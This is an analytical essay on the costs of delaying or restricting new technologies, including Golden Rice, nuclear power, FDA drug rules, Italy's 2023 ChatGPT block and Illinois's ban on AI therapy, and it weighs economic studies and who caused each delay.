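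Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in poorer countries, reject the claim that activists kept Golden Rice from farmers. In *The Philippines has rated 'Golden Rice' safe, but farmers might not plant it*, they note that nobody had yet offered it to farmers for planting, which they attribute to poor yields and difficult breeding. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* supports their point about yields, reporting that in 2016 researchers still had trouble producing strains that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew. Poor farmers would have had little reason to plant a lower-yielding rice even if it were legal.

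Wesseler and Zilberman reply that regulation slowed the breeding. Each time scientists insert the new genes, the genes land in a different place in the plant's DNA. Regulators approve each insertion, called an event, separately. Approval is expensive, so developers choose one event and cross it into local varieties over many generations. If the event turns out to reduce yields, they have to start again with another. Wesseler and Zilberman argue that testing many events in parallel would have been faster and more likely to succeed, but that the rules made it too expensive.

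This is a plausible explanation of why the breeding took so long, so a record of poor yields does not rule out regulation as a cause. But opponents are responsible for this part of the delay only if regulators would have chosen cheaper rules without the campaigns. The reply states that the delay from regulation in India is "mainly induced by opposition", and cites the country's rejection of engineered eggplant. That decision came in 2010, eight years after the assumed start.

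The attribution makes a large difference to the result. Suppose that the crop would not have been ready before 2007 under any rules, and that opponents held it up for the next five years. Valued in 2002, their share is:

$2.76 billion × (e^(−5 × 0.02955) − e^(−10 × 0.02955)) = about $327 million

The technical problems then account for the other $380 million, more than half of the total, and opponents' share of the lost health falls to about 660,000 discounted DALYs. If the breeding problems had nothing to do with regulation and lasted beyond 2012, opponents caused none of the delay in that decade. Opponents caused the full $707 million cost if regulation caused all of the breeding problems and opposition caused the regulation. The evidence is too limited to choose a figure within this range, although a launch in 2002 looks unlikely whichever explanation is right.

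### The Philippines approves the crop and a court stops it

The effect of opposition is easier to trace in the Philippines, where Golden Rice received a permit. According to PhilRice, food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States judged the rice safe in 2018, and the Philippine authorities did so in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting. The decision followed more than a decade of field tests that anti-GM activists strongly opposed, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Philippines approves commercial use of genetically engineered rice* (2021).

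Planting began on a small scale. In Pangasinan province, PhilRice allocated 120 kg of seed to six growers for three hectares, according to the agriculture department's Ilocos office. Officials directed the rice to areas with high malnutrition and did not yet produce it commercially.

In October 2022 opponents led by MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and non-governmental organisations, asked the Philippine Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant (Palasan Law, *SC issues Writ of Kalikasan on genetically modified rice and eggplant products*). They sought a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy for large-scale environmental damage. The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023, and the Court of Appeals then considered the evidence. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit for Golden Rice and ordered PhilRice to stop propagating it. The court modified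 its decision that August but kept the ban.

PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, Arcalas reported in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged* (November 2024). More than a year later, the court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to a US Department of Agriculture report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). News coverage up to early October 2026 reports no ruling on the appeal.

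Supporters have also tried to influence the judges. ISAAA and the industry group CropLife Philippines held a two-day seminar on crop biotechnology starting on 30 September 2026. Members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended, and the programme included a visit to a seed plant.

Organised opposition has fairly clearly caused the delay since April 2024, when a court stopped the crop at opponents' request even though it had a permit and some growers had seed. The cost is less certain. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a 2004 study that put the crop's net benefit to the Philippines at $16–88 million a year. At that rate, a delay of two and a half years would eventually cost $40–220 million before discounting, if the ban ended now and adoption then followed its earlier course. The true figure is probably near the low end or below it, because the Philippines has reduced vitamin A deficiency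 since the study, as Wesseler and Zilberman acknowledge in their reply. Very little of the loss can have occurred yet, because growers had planted so little of the crop.

The ban has little option value. The Court of Appeals cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects on the environment. But the April order also stopped officials from approving new field tests, according to the article that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted, and the US report says that government projects to support the crop have halted. If nobody is gathering evidence, h is close to zero in Wesseler and Zilberman's model. The threshold then rises to the crop's whole net value, and waiting makes sense only if the expected harm is greater than that. To defend the ban on those terms, opponents would need evidence of a very large harm.

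### Which rice Filipino farmers planted in 2026

The crop reported in 2026 as a new Golden Rice harvest in the Philippines was Zinc Rice 2. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) announced a harvest of "Malusog Rice, commonly known as Golden Rice". Malusog is the local brand name for Golden Rice, but the same article later names the crop as Zinc Rice 2, as does PhilRice's own account, *Healthier rice posts high yield in Ilocos Norte*. A farmer there, Ricky de Guzman, harvested 8.14 tonnes per hectare, about twice the national average. A Golden Rice harvest would have breached the court's order.

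Other reports concern HIZ039, the rice engineered for iron and zinc. It is easy to confuse with the other two because PhilRice is responsible for all three.

| Rice | Added nutrient | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice (Malusog 1) | Beta-carotene | Permit revoked in April 2024; appeal pending |
| HIZ039 | Iron and zinc: about 10 and 35 parts per million | Planting permit granted on 27 April 2026; not yet registered as a variety |
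| Zinc Rice 2 | Zinc: about 20 parts per million | Approved in 2021; farmers grow it |

Neither zinc rice can replace Golden Rice, since neither addresses vitamin A deficiency. PhilRice applied for a permit to plant HIZ039 in October 2025 and received it about six months later, while the ban on Golden Rice was in force, so by then opposition was not blocking approval of every engineered food crop. Golden Rice had been approved for commercial planting five years earlier, although Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* calls HIZ039 the first genetically modified rice to receive that approval. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend HIZ039 as well. It argues that the rice could harm health and crop diversity, and that poverty and low wages cause the malnutrition the rice is meant to relieve.

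## Nuclear power and medicines: studies of what happened after restrictions changed

The Golden Rice estimate depends on forecasts of what would have happened if Indian farmers had planted the crop. When a government suddenly closes nuclear power stations or speeds up its review of medicines, economists can measure what happens to prices, pollution and deaths. If the change had an outside cause, they call it a natural experiment, because they can compare places or times that were otherwise alike.

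These studies still need a counterfactual, because nobody can observe Germany in 2015 with its old reactors running, but they can estimate it from how real power stations and patients behaved. They are much better at measuring the effects of a restriction than at establishing who caused it. A good natural experiment requires a sudden event unrelated to the technology's own costs. In the nuclear studies that event is an accident, so it is hard to separate the accident's role in causing the restriction from the campaigners' role.

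### Japan after Fukushima

After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's reactors stopped one after another. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that people used less electricity as it became more expensive, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. The study could compare regions because prices rose more in those that had relied more on nuclear power.

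A 2019 version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, reported price rises of up to 38% and estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If people elsewhere responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. For comparison, the paper cites a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of about 1,200 deaths from the evacuation.

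The comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake, because closing reactors could not prevent deaths from an accident that had already happened. The benefit to weigh against the 1,280 deaths is the lower chance of another accident, which is much harder to estimate.

People used less electricity partly because prices rose and partly because the government ran campaigns asking them to save it. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised deaths, mainly on very hot days when people used less air conditioning. They attribute most of the fall in consumption to motives other than price. Both studies find that the shutdown led to deaths, but the price study may attribute some of the campaigns' effect to higher prices.

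Neither team measures the effect of protest. The reactors stopped because of the accident and the safety inspections that followed, and in practice restarting them required local governments' consent. Opponents may have lengthened the shutdown, but the full harm it caused can't be attributed to them.

### Germany's early closures

Around 2000, a German government that included the Green Party negotiated an end to nuclear power by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s, then reversed the extension after the Fukushima accident. Eight of the country's 17 reactors closed in 2011, one more closed in 2015, and another closed in 2017.

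Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how the other power stations would have run if those ten reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and each plant's characteristics, and used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. Comparing the two predictions, they found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then put a price on the extra fuel, carbon emissions and air pollution.

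The 2020 working paper estimated that Germany's nuclear phaseout cost about $12 billion a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, air pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of that, or about $7.9 million for each of the 1,100 deaths. Valuing each death at half as much would reduce the total to roughly $8 billion. The published article (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered the estimate to €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths, so news stories that quote $12 billion are using a superseded figure. At a 3% discount rate, ten years at the published cost would total €26–69 billion.

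Jarvis and colleagues had hourly output data for individual plants only for 2015–2017, after the eight oldest reactors had closed. They used each plant's response to different levels of demand in those years to infer how it would have behaved when the reactors were still running. Germany was also building wind and solar power quickly, and the closures may have encouraged this. But emLab's *Out of phase*, a University of California summary of the research, reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear output after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

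Fewer accidents would make up for the cost of the closures only if accidents were far more likely or far more expensive than assumed here. American reactors of the same generation have an estimated one-in-20,000 chance of core damage each year, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). For ten reactors, that is one in 2,000. If an accident cost €300 billion, closing them would save an average of €150 million a year. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, the saving would be €1.5 billion a year, half the lowest estimate of the cost.

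Protest played a part in the decision. Germans had demonstrated against nuclear sites since the 1970s, and about 250,000 people marched in the weeks after Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues write that the political pressure forced Merkel's government to act. But the same movement had just failed to stop the extension, so it probably needed the accident to win. And the accident might not have closed any German reactors without the decades of campaigning before it. If both were necessary, removing either one would have avoided the whole loss of €3–8 billion a year. The full amount can then be attributed to each, and adding the two together would count it twice.

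In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the policy. Campaigners may have helped form that opinion over 40 years, but following a large majority is different from giving in to a small, well-organised group.

### The slowdown after Chernobyl

In a preliminary draft, Makarin and colleagues study a much larger change. They compare reactor numbers before and after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After the accident, annual growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.301 reactors in the average country. Almost all of this fall was in 15 democracies.

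They multiply 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing plants. Satellite measurements suggest that particle pollution falls in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opens, and from this fall they estimate that each plant saves about 816,000 life years. Multiplying that by the number of missing plants gives a global loss of roughly 318 million life years.

They warn readers not to take this figure literally. One problem is that 389 is the number of reactors, while the pollution estimate is for a whole plant, which counts as open once its first reactor is running. Many plants have several reactors. If each missing plant would have had two reactors, the estimated loss falls to about 159 million life years.

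The number of missing reactors is also uncertain. When the researchers control for national income, the yearly fall in growth is 0.683 instead of 0.301, which would imply 882 missing reactors. For both estimates, they assume that construction would have continued at its earlier pace for nearly four decades. They mainly compare the years before and after 1986, so the estimated effect of Chernobyl also includes anything else that slowed construction after that date. They could not estimate how many meltdowns the missing reactors would have caused, but they find that democracies kept older, riskier reactors running for longer.

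The politics has been studied more carefully, and the evidence suggests that the fossil fuel industry played a larger role than protesters. In the United States, fossil fuel companies raised their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, and by about 49% over the following decade, although neither rise is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money. The pattern was strongest in close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident, even though the companies did not buy more advertising.

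In Britain, unions could sponsor Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, members sponsored by miners' unions gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month, or about three every two years, while those sponsored by other unions showed no such change. The average for all members was 0.02 a month. But the rise began only in 1987, as an election approached, and the miners had lost a long strike in 1985, so the members they sponsored had reasons to defend coal apart from Chernobyl. A central board made most British decisions about nuclear power, so speeches had limited influence.

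These results fit Comin and Hobijn's theory that producers of an old technology try to block a new one. But Makarin and colleagues' figure of 389 reactors is for the whole slowdown, including the part that came from voters who feared another accident. They do not estimate how many reactors lobbying stopped.

### Protest, politics and construction costs

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to examine why some achieved more than others. He classified each country by how open its political system was to new demands and how capable its government was of carrying out policy.

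| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | 1980 referendum and a plan to phase out nuclear power |
| United States | Yes | No | Delays and stalemate |
| France | No | Yes | Programme largely unaffected |
| West Germany | No | No | Delays and stalemate |

In Kitschelt's account, opponents in an open political system work through elections, lobbying and the courts, while those in a closed one turn to confrontation. A strong government can adopt their demands or build despite them, but a weak one can do neither, so projects take longer and become more expensive. On this account, the size of a movement is a poor guide to how much delay it causes.

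This helps to explain why large protests in France had so little effect. But the comparison has only one country of each type, so any other difference between the four could explain the results. France, for example, had little coal or oil of its own and a state-owned utility that built many reactors to a few standard designs. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter with data on more countries, supports a weaker version of the claim. It concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to turn policy against nuclear power.

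Another explanation barely involves opponents. IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, describes a study of when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, every rich or large country with fast-growing electricity demand introduced nuclear power, except some with very large fossil fuel resources. By the 1990s, few such countries remained to adopt it. This better explains why new countries stopped adopting nuclear power than why countries such as the United States stopped adding reactors.

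American utilities stopped ordering reactors long before Chernobyl. They never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about three decades. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, borrowing had become expensive and construction costs were rising. The reactors that opened in the early 1980s came from older orders, so the rapid growth in reactors just before 1986 is a poor basis for predicting what would have followed. Makarin and colleagues extrapolate that trend to estimate 173 missing American reactors.

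Rising costs are the most serious rival explanation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in France, and fell in South Korea, so nuclear technology doesn't have to become more expensive as countries build more of it. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the American rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision.

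Costs and opposition are hard to separate, however, because opposition can raise costs. Regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was under construction, and builders then had to redo work while paying interest on their loans. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states. In states with more pro-environmental politics, nuclear plants cost more to build but coal plants did not. Higher wages or land prices should have made coal plants more expensive too, whereas many environmentalists of the period preferred coal to nuclear power. The study describes its evidence that local opposition matters as only suggestive, and those states may also have had stricter nuclear regulators for other reasons.

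Reactor projects can also run late and over budget for reasons that have little to do with opponents. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors because of delays and cost overruns. The estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and construction continued only with federal support. Protest probably caused a substantial part of the delay in West Germany and some of it in the United States, but these studies are not enough to estimate its share of the worldwide slowdown.

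### The American drug lag

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe. In 1962 Congress also required evidence that it works, and ended a rule under which an application took effect automatically if the drug regulator, the FDA, did not object in time. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman calculated what the new law cost.

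Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. He also estimated how much consumers saved by no longer buying useless drugs. He concluded that, on balance, the law was like a 5–10% tax on everything Americans spent on medicines.

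The pharmacologist William Wardell named the problem the "drug lag" when he compared the United States with Britain. *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

Critics objected that new drug introductions had peaked around 1959 and were already falling before the law took effect. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster would have made companies more cautious whatever the law. Peltzman's method cannot separate these causes because it has no comparison country. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain. It found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about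 threefold in Britain. If other causes would have reduced American productivity as much as Britain's fell, the law roughly halved what was left. Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

A second criticism is that Peltzman overvalued the missing drugs. He inferred quality largely from what doctors and patients bought, reasoning that a useless drug would lose sales once people had tried it. But many patients recover without treatment, so doctors can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. The FDA reviewed medicines approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The savings from the law were therefore probably larger than Peltzman thought.

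Missing out on a drug available in Britain did not always harm American patients. British doctors could prescribe practolol, a heart drug, from 1970, but American regulators never approved it. It damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

### User fees and faster approval

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to aim to review most standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates what patients and companies gained from the extra speed and what patients lost from unsafe drugs. This is a narrower question than Peltzman's, because the law changed how quickly the FDA reviewed evidence but not the standard of evidence.

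Their method resembles the delay formula but uses a drug's sales over time instead of a steady yearly benefit. Faster approval shifts the whole sales curve earlier. They estimated how much sooner drugs arrived because of the fees and what the earlier sales were worth to buyers and sellers.

| Effect of the fees | In money | In life years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to consumers | $7–20 billion | 70,000–200,000 |
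| Gain to producers | $7–11 billion | 70,000–110,000 |
| Total gain | $14–31 billion | 140,000–310,000 |
| Loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe | – | At most about 56,000 |

In the published comparison, the total gain from speed is at least 2.5 times the 56,000 life years lost. Philipson and colleagues calculated that gain by converting money into life years at $100,000 each, not by counting patients who lived longer, so it includes company profits. At the same rate, consumers alone gained the equivalent of 70,000 to 200,000 life years, and the lower figure is only slightly above the loss.

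However, the 56,000 figure is deliberately pessimistic. It attributes all the harm from drugs that were submitted under the fee system and later withdrawn to faster review, although the FDA would have approved some of them under a slower system too. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) gives a reason to worry about these, because it found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. This suggests that reviewers rushed some decisions, which a simple comparison of withdrawals before and after 1992 might miss. The fees probably did more good than harm, but this is less certain than the headline figures imply.

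No one was obviously to blame for the delay before 1992 either. The FDA had too few reviewers, and it became faster when Congress let it collect fees to hire more. A study of how much patients lost in the slow years would measure the harm from understaffing rather than from any campaign against medicines.

### Thalidomide

The best-known case of a useful delay began in September 1960, when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Doctors in Europe already prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness. The FDA then had 60 days to object to an application. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, while the company pressed her to approve the drug.

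Kelsey became concerned about thalidomide because of reports of nerve damage in long-term users, and then asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. She did not know that it caused birth defects. The German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to malformed limbs, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials.

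The delay was very valuable because the damage was permanent and new information arrived during the wait. But much of that information came from families in countries that had not waited. If every country had held the drug back without testing it in pregnancy, none would have learned about the defects. A regulator that waits can learn from early use elsewhere without exposing its own population to the risk, so waiting might work less well if all countries did it.

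Thalidomide is also weaker evidence for the 1962 law than it seems. The disaster persuaded Congress to pass the law, but Kelsey had already stopped the drug under the 1938 safety rule. The part of the new law that Peltzman criticised required proof that a drug works, not that it is safe.

### ACT UP

Organised groups sometimes campaign against delay. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York in March 1987, when AIDS killed most people who developed it. Its members argued that someone who would probably die within two years could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would not. Waiting for more information would do little for a patient who died before it arrived.

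On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 of them. Later that month the agency issued rules to speed up the development and approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. Activists helped design a "parallel track" that gave experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in blood counts, while the company continues to study whether patients live longer.

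ACT UP may not deserve credit for all of this, because the attribution problem applies to campaigns for speed as well. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in the month the group was founded, after a review of less than four months. In August 1988, two months before the protest, Vice-President George Bush's task force on deregulation had asked the agency for faster procedures. Drug companies wanted them too. Steven Epstein's history of AIDS activism, *Impure Science* (1996), makes a good case that activists changed how researchers ran trials and who could join them, which neither the companies nor the task force had sought in the same way. It is much less clear how many months activists took off the approval of any particular drug.

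Some activists later came to value evidence that took longer to gather. In 1993 the Concorde trial found that giving AZT to people before they had symptoms did not help them live longer. The following year the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, urged the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to a new drug, saquinavir, until its maker had begun a larger trial. Other activists objected because they wanted the drug immediately.

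## When access to AI software was restricted

In spring 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for four weeks. This let economists compare Italian programmers and companies with those in other European countries, much as they had compared Japanese regions after the reactors stopped.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI found a fault in ChatGPT that had exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, saying it had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

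Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the Garante gave no warning before blocking ChatGPT and was not responding to lobbying by professions that the tool threatened. The block is therefore a good natural experiment on losing an AI tool, but a poor example of organised opposition.

The legal dispute lasted much longer than the block. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine over jurisdiction, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

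### What programmers lost

Three studies measure the effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote a draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), then replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The third study is *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

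| Study | GitHub users | Part of the block covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 draft | About 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First five working days | Software releases down about 50% for two days, then back to normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No significant change in overall output; newer users more active |
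| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Output down 6.4%; newest users down 15.2% |

The 50% figure in the draft covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program, published by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time finding ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day and then declined over the next three.

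In the 2024 study, the one clear loss for Italian users as a whole was that the share who closed an "issue" (a bug report or request) on a given day fell by about a third. People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the restriction, and project owners accepted more of the code they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the ChatGPT of 2023 slowed beginners down with wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite a test in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong.

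Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. They counted every change a user made, while the main results of the 2024 study are based only on whether a user was active that day. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count every action, so the difference in measurement can't fully explain the disagreement. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, one as the newer half of users and the other as the newest quarter. A 2026 study in *Science* found that AI coding tools mainly benefit people with substantial work experience, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026). That finding fits the 2024 result better, but it doesn't settle what happened in Italy.

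How fast the effect faded is also uncertain. In the weekly figures from Bonabi and colleagues, Italian output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the block, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first week's fall is statistically significant at the 5% level. The fourth week included Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday that fell on a Tuesday. The study adjusts for working days but not for people who also took the Monday off, so the fourth week's fall may have little to do with ChatGPT.

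Programmers had few legal substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Bard and Claude were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, remained available. The losses were similar whether or not Copilot supported the programming language, which suggests that few people switched to it.

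A 6.4% fall over 20 working days is about 1.3 days of public coding per programmer. If the 2024 study is right, the overall loss was close to zero. None of the three studies estimates the value of the age check or the new right to object, so none gives a net cost.

### What investors thought

Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices, which reflect what investors expect over many years. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. Companies in information and professional services, where ChatGPT could do more of the work, lost about 9% relative to their matches during the block. Smaller and younger companies also did worse. There was no measurable reaction in the Italian market as a whole.

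The 9% is too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, even a whole month's profit is only 0.4% of its value. Investors may have expected longer restrictions, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. If so, prices should have recovered at least partly when the service returned, but the researchers found no notable recovery in the next two months. Something else may have hurt these companies in April 2023. The calculation also gives large companies more weight, so bad news at a few of them could greatly affect the result.

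The evidence on financial analysts is better, because it compares people who followed the same company. Analysts based in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month than analysts abroad. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate. This is good evidence that some professionals already relied on ChatGPT four months after its release.

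### A longer block today

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the Italian block was short, that some programmers had never used ChatGPT, and that others got around the restriction. The tools have also changed a great deal. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 programmers through three generations of AI tools. Tools that complete code raised the number of changes programmers made by 40%. Adding agents that write code on request brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

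Programmers have also reorganised their work around AI tools. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, pays experienced programmers to do tasks and randomly assigns which ones they may use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, although both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is larger, because 30–50% of participants withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of their assigned no-AI tasks.

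A sudden block today would therefore probably cost much more per day than the one in 2023. Multiplying that daily cost by the number of days could overstate the total for a long block, because people would find substitutes and relearn old methods. It could also understate the total if beginners had never learned to work without AI. The Italian data can't show which effect would be larger.

### Apps that never appeared

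The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied the law's effect on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half.

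They used a model of the app market to estimate how much users lost as a result. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when fewer apps enter, some of the missing ones would have been popular. In the model, the law lowers both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study has no control group. The law took effect everywhere in the EU on the same day, so a change in Google's own policies around that time could look like an effect of the law. The response concludes that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law. The model's estimate for users depends more on how many apps never entered, but that figure also comes from comparing the periods before and after May 2018.

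The number of apps is a poor measure of welfare. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the law made apps less intrusive, and the one-third loss does not account for the value of that privacy. Many of the missing apps may also have had hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues found that when AI made programming cheaper, the number of new apps in four app stores rose moderately but total use did not. If extra apps in the 2020s added nothing to total use, losing a similar number in 2018 may have harmed users less than the model implies.

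### Late launches in Europe

European users have waited for several AI products, usually because of privacy or competition law. In the clearest case of organised opposition, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries in June 2024 against a plan by Meta, the owner of Facebook, to train AI on users' posts. Ireland's regulator asked Meta to pause, and the company said it could not launch its AI assistant in Europe for the time being. Meta launched a version with fewer features in March 2025. Noyb probably caused part of that nine-month delay, although regulators were already examining the plan and Meta could have launched a version that did not use Europeans' posts.

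Apple's delay is harder to attribute. Apple said in June 2024 that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might prevent it from releasing its new AI features in the EU that year. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones the following spring. Support for French, German, Italian and Spanish arrived with the European launch, which means many Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language anyway. Apple also opposed the law, so its explanation isn't neutral evidence.

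Each user probably lost little in both cases, because ChatGPT and other assistants remained available in Europe. In the delay formula, b is the extra value of Meta's or Apple's product over the one people used in the meantime.

### AI therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and supporting work, but not to treat clients or make therapeutic decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for the law. Its members see what goes wrong in mental health care, and some also compete with the software. Olson expected small groups like this, with a lot at stake, to organise well.

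The best evidence for a benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues written with the help of therapists. In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues gave 106 adults access to it for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list. All had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among chatbot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, more than in the waiting-list group. But people on a waiting list receive no attention, so it is easy for a treatment to do better. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which an ordinary app may not offer.

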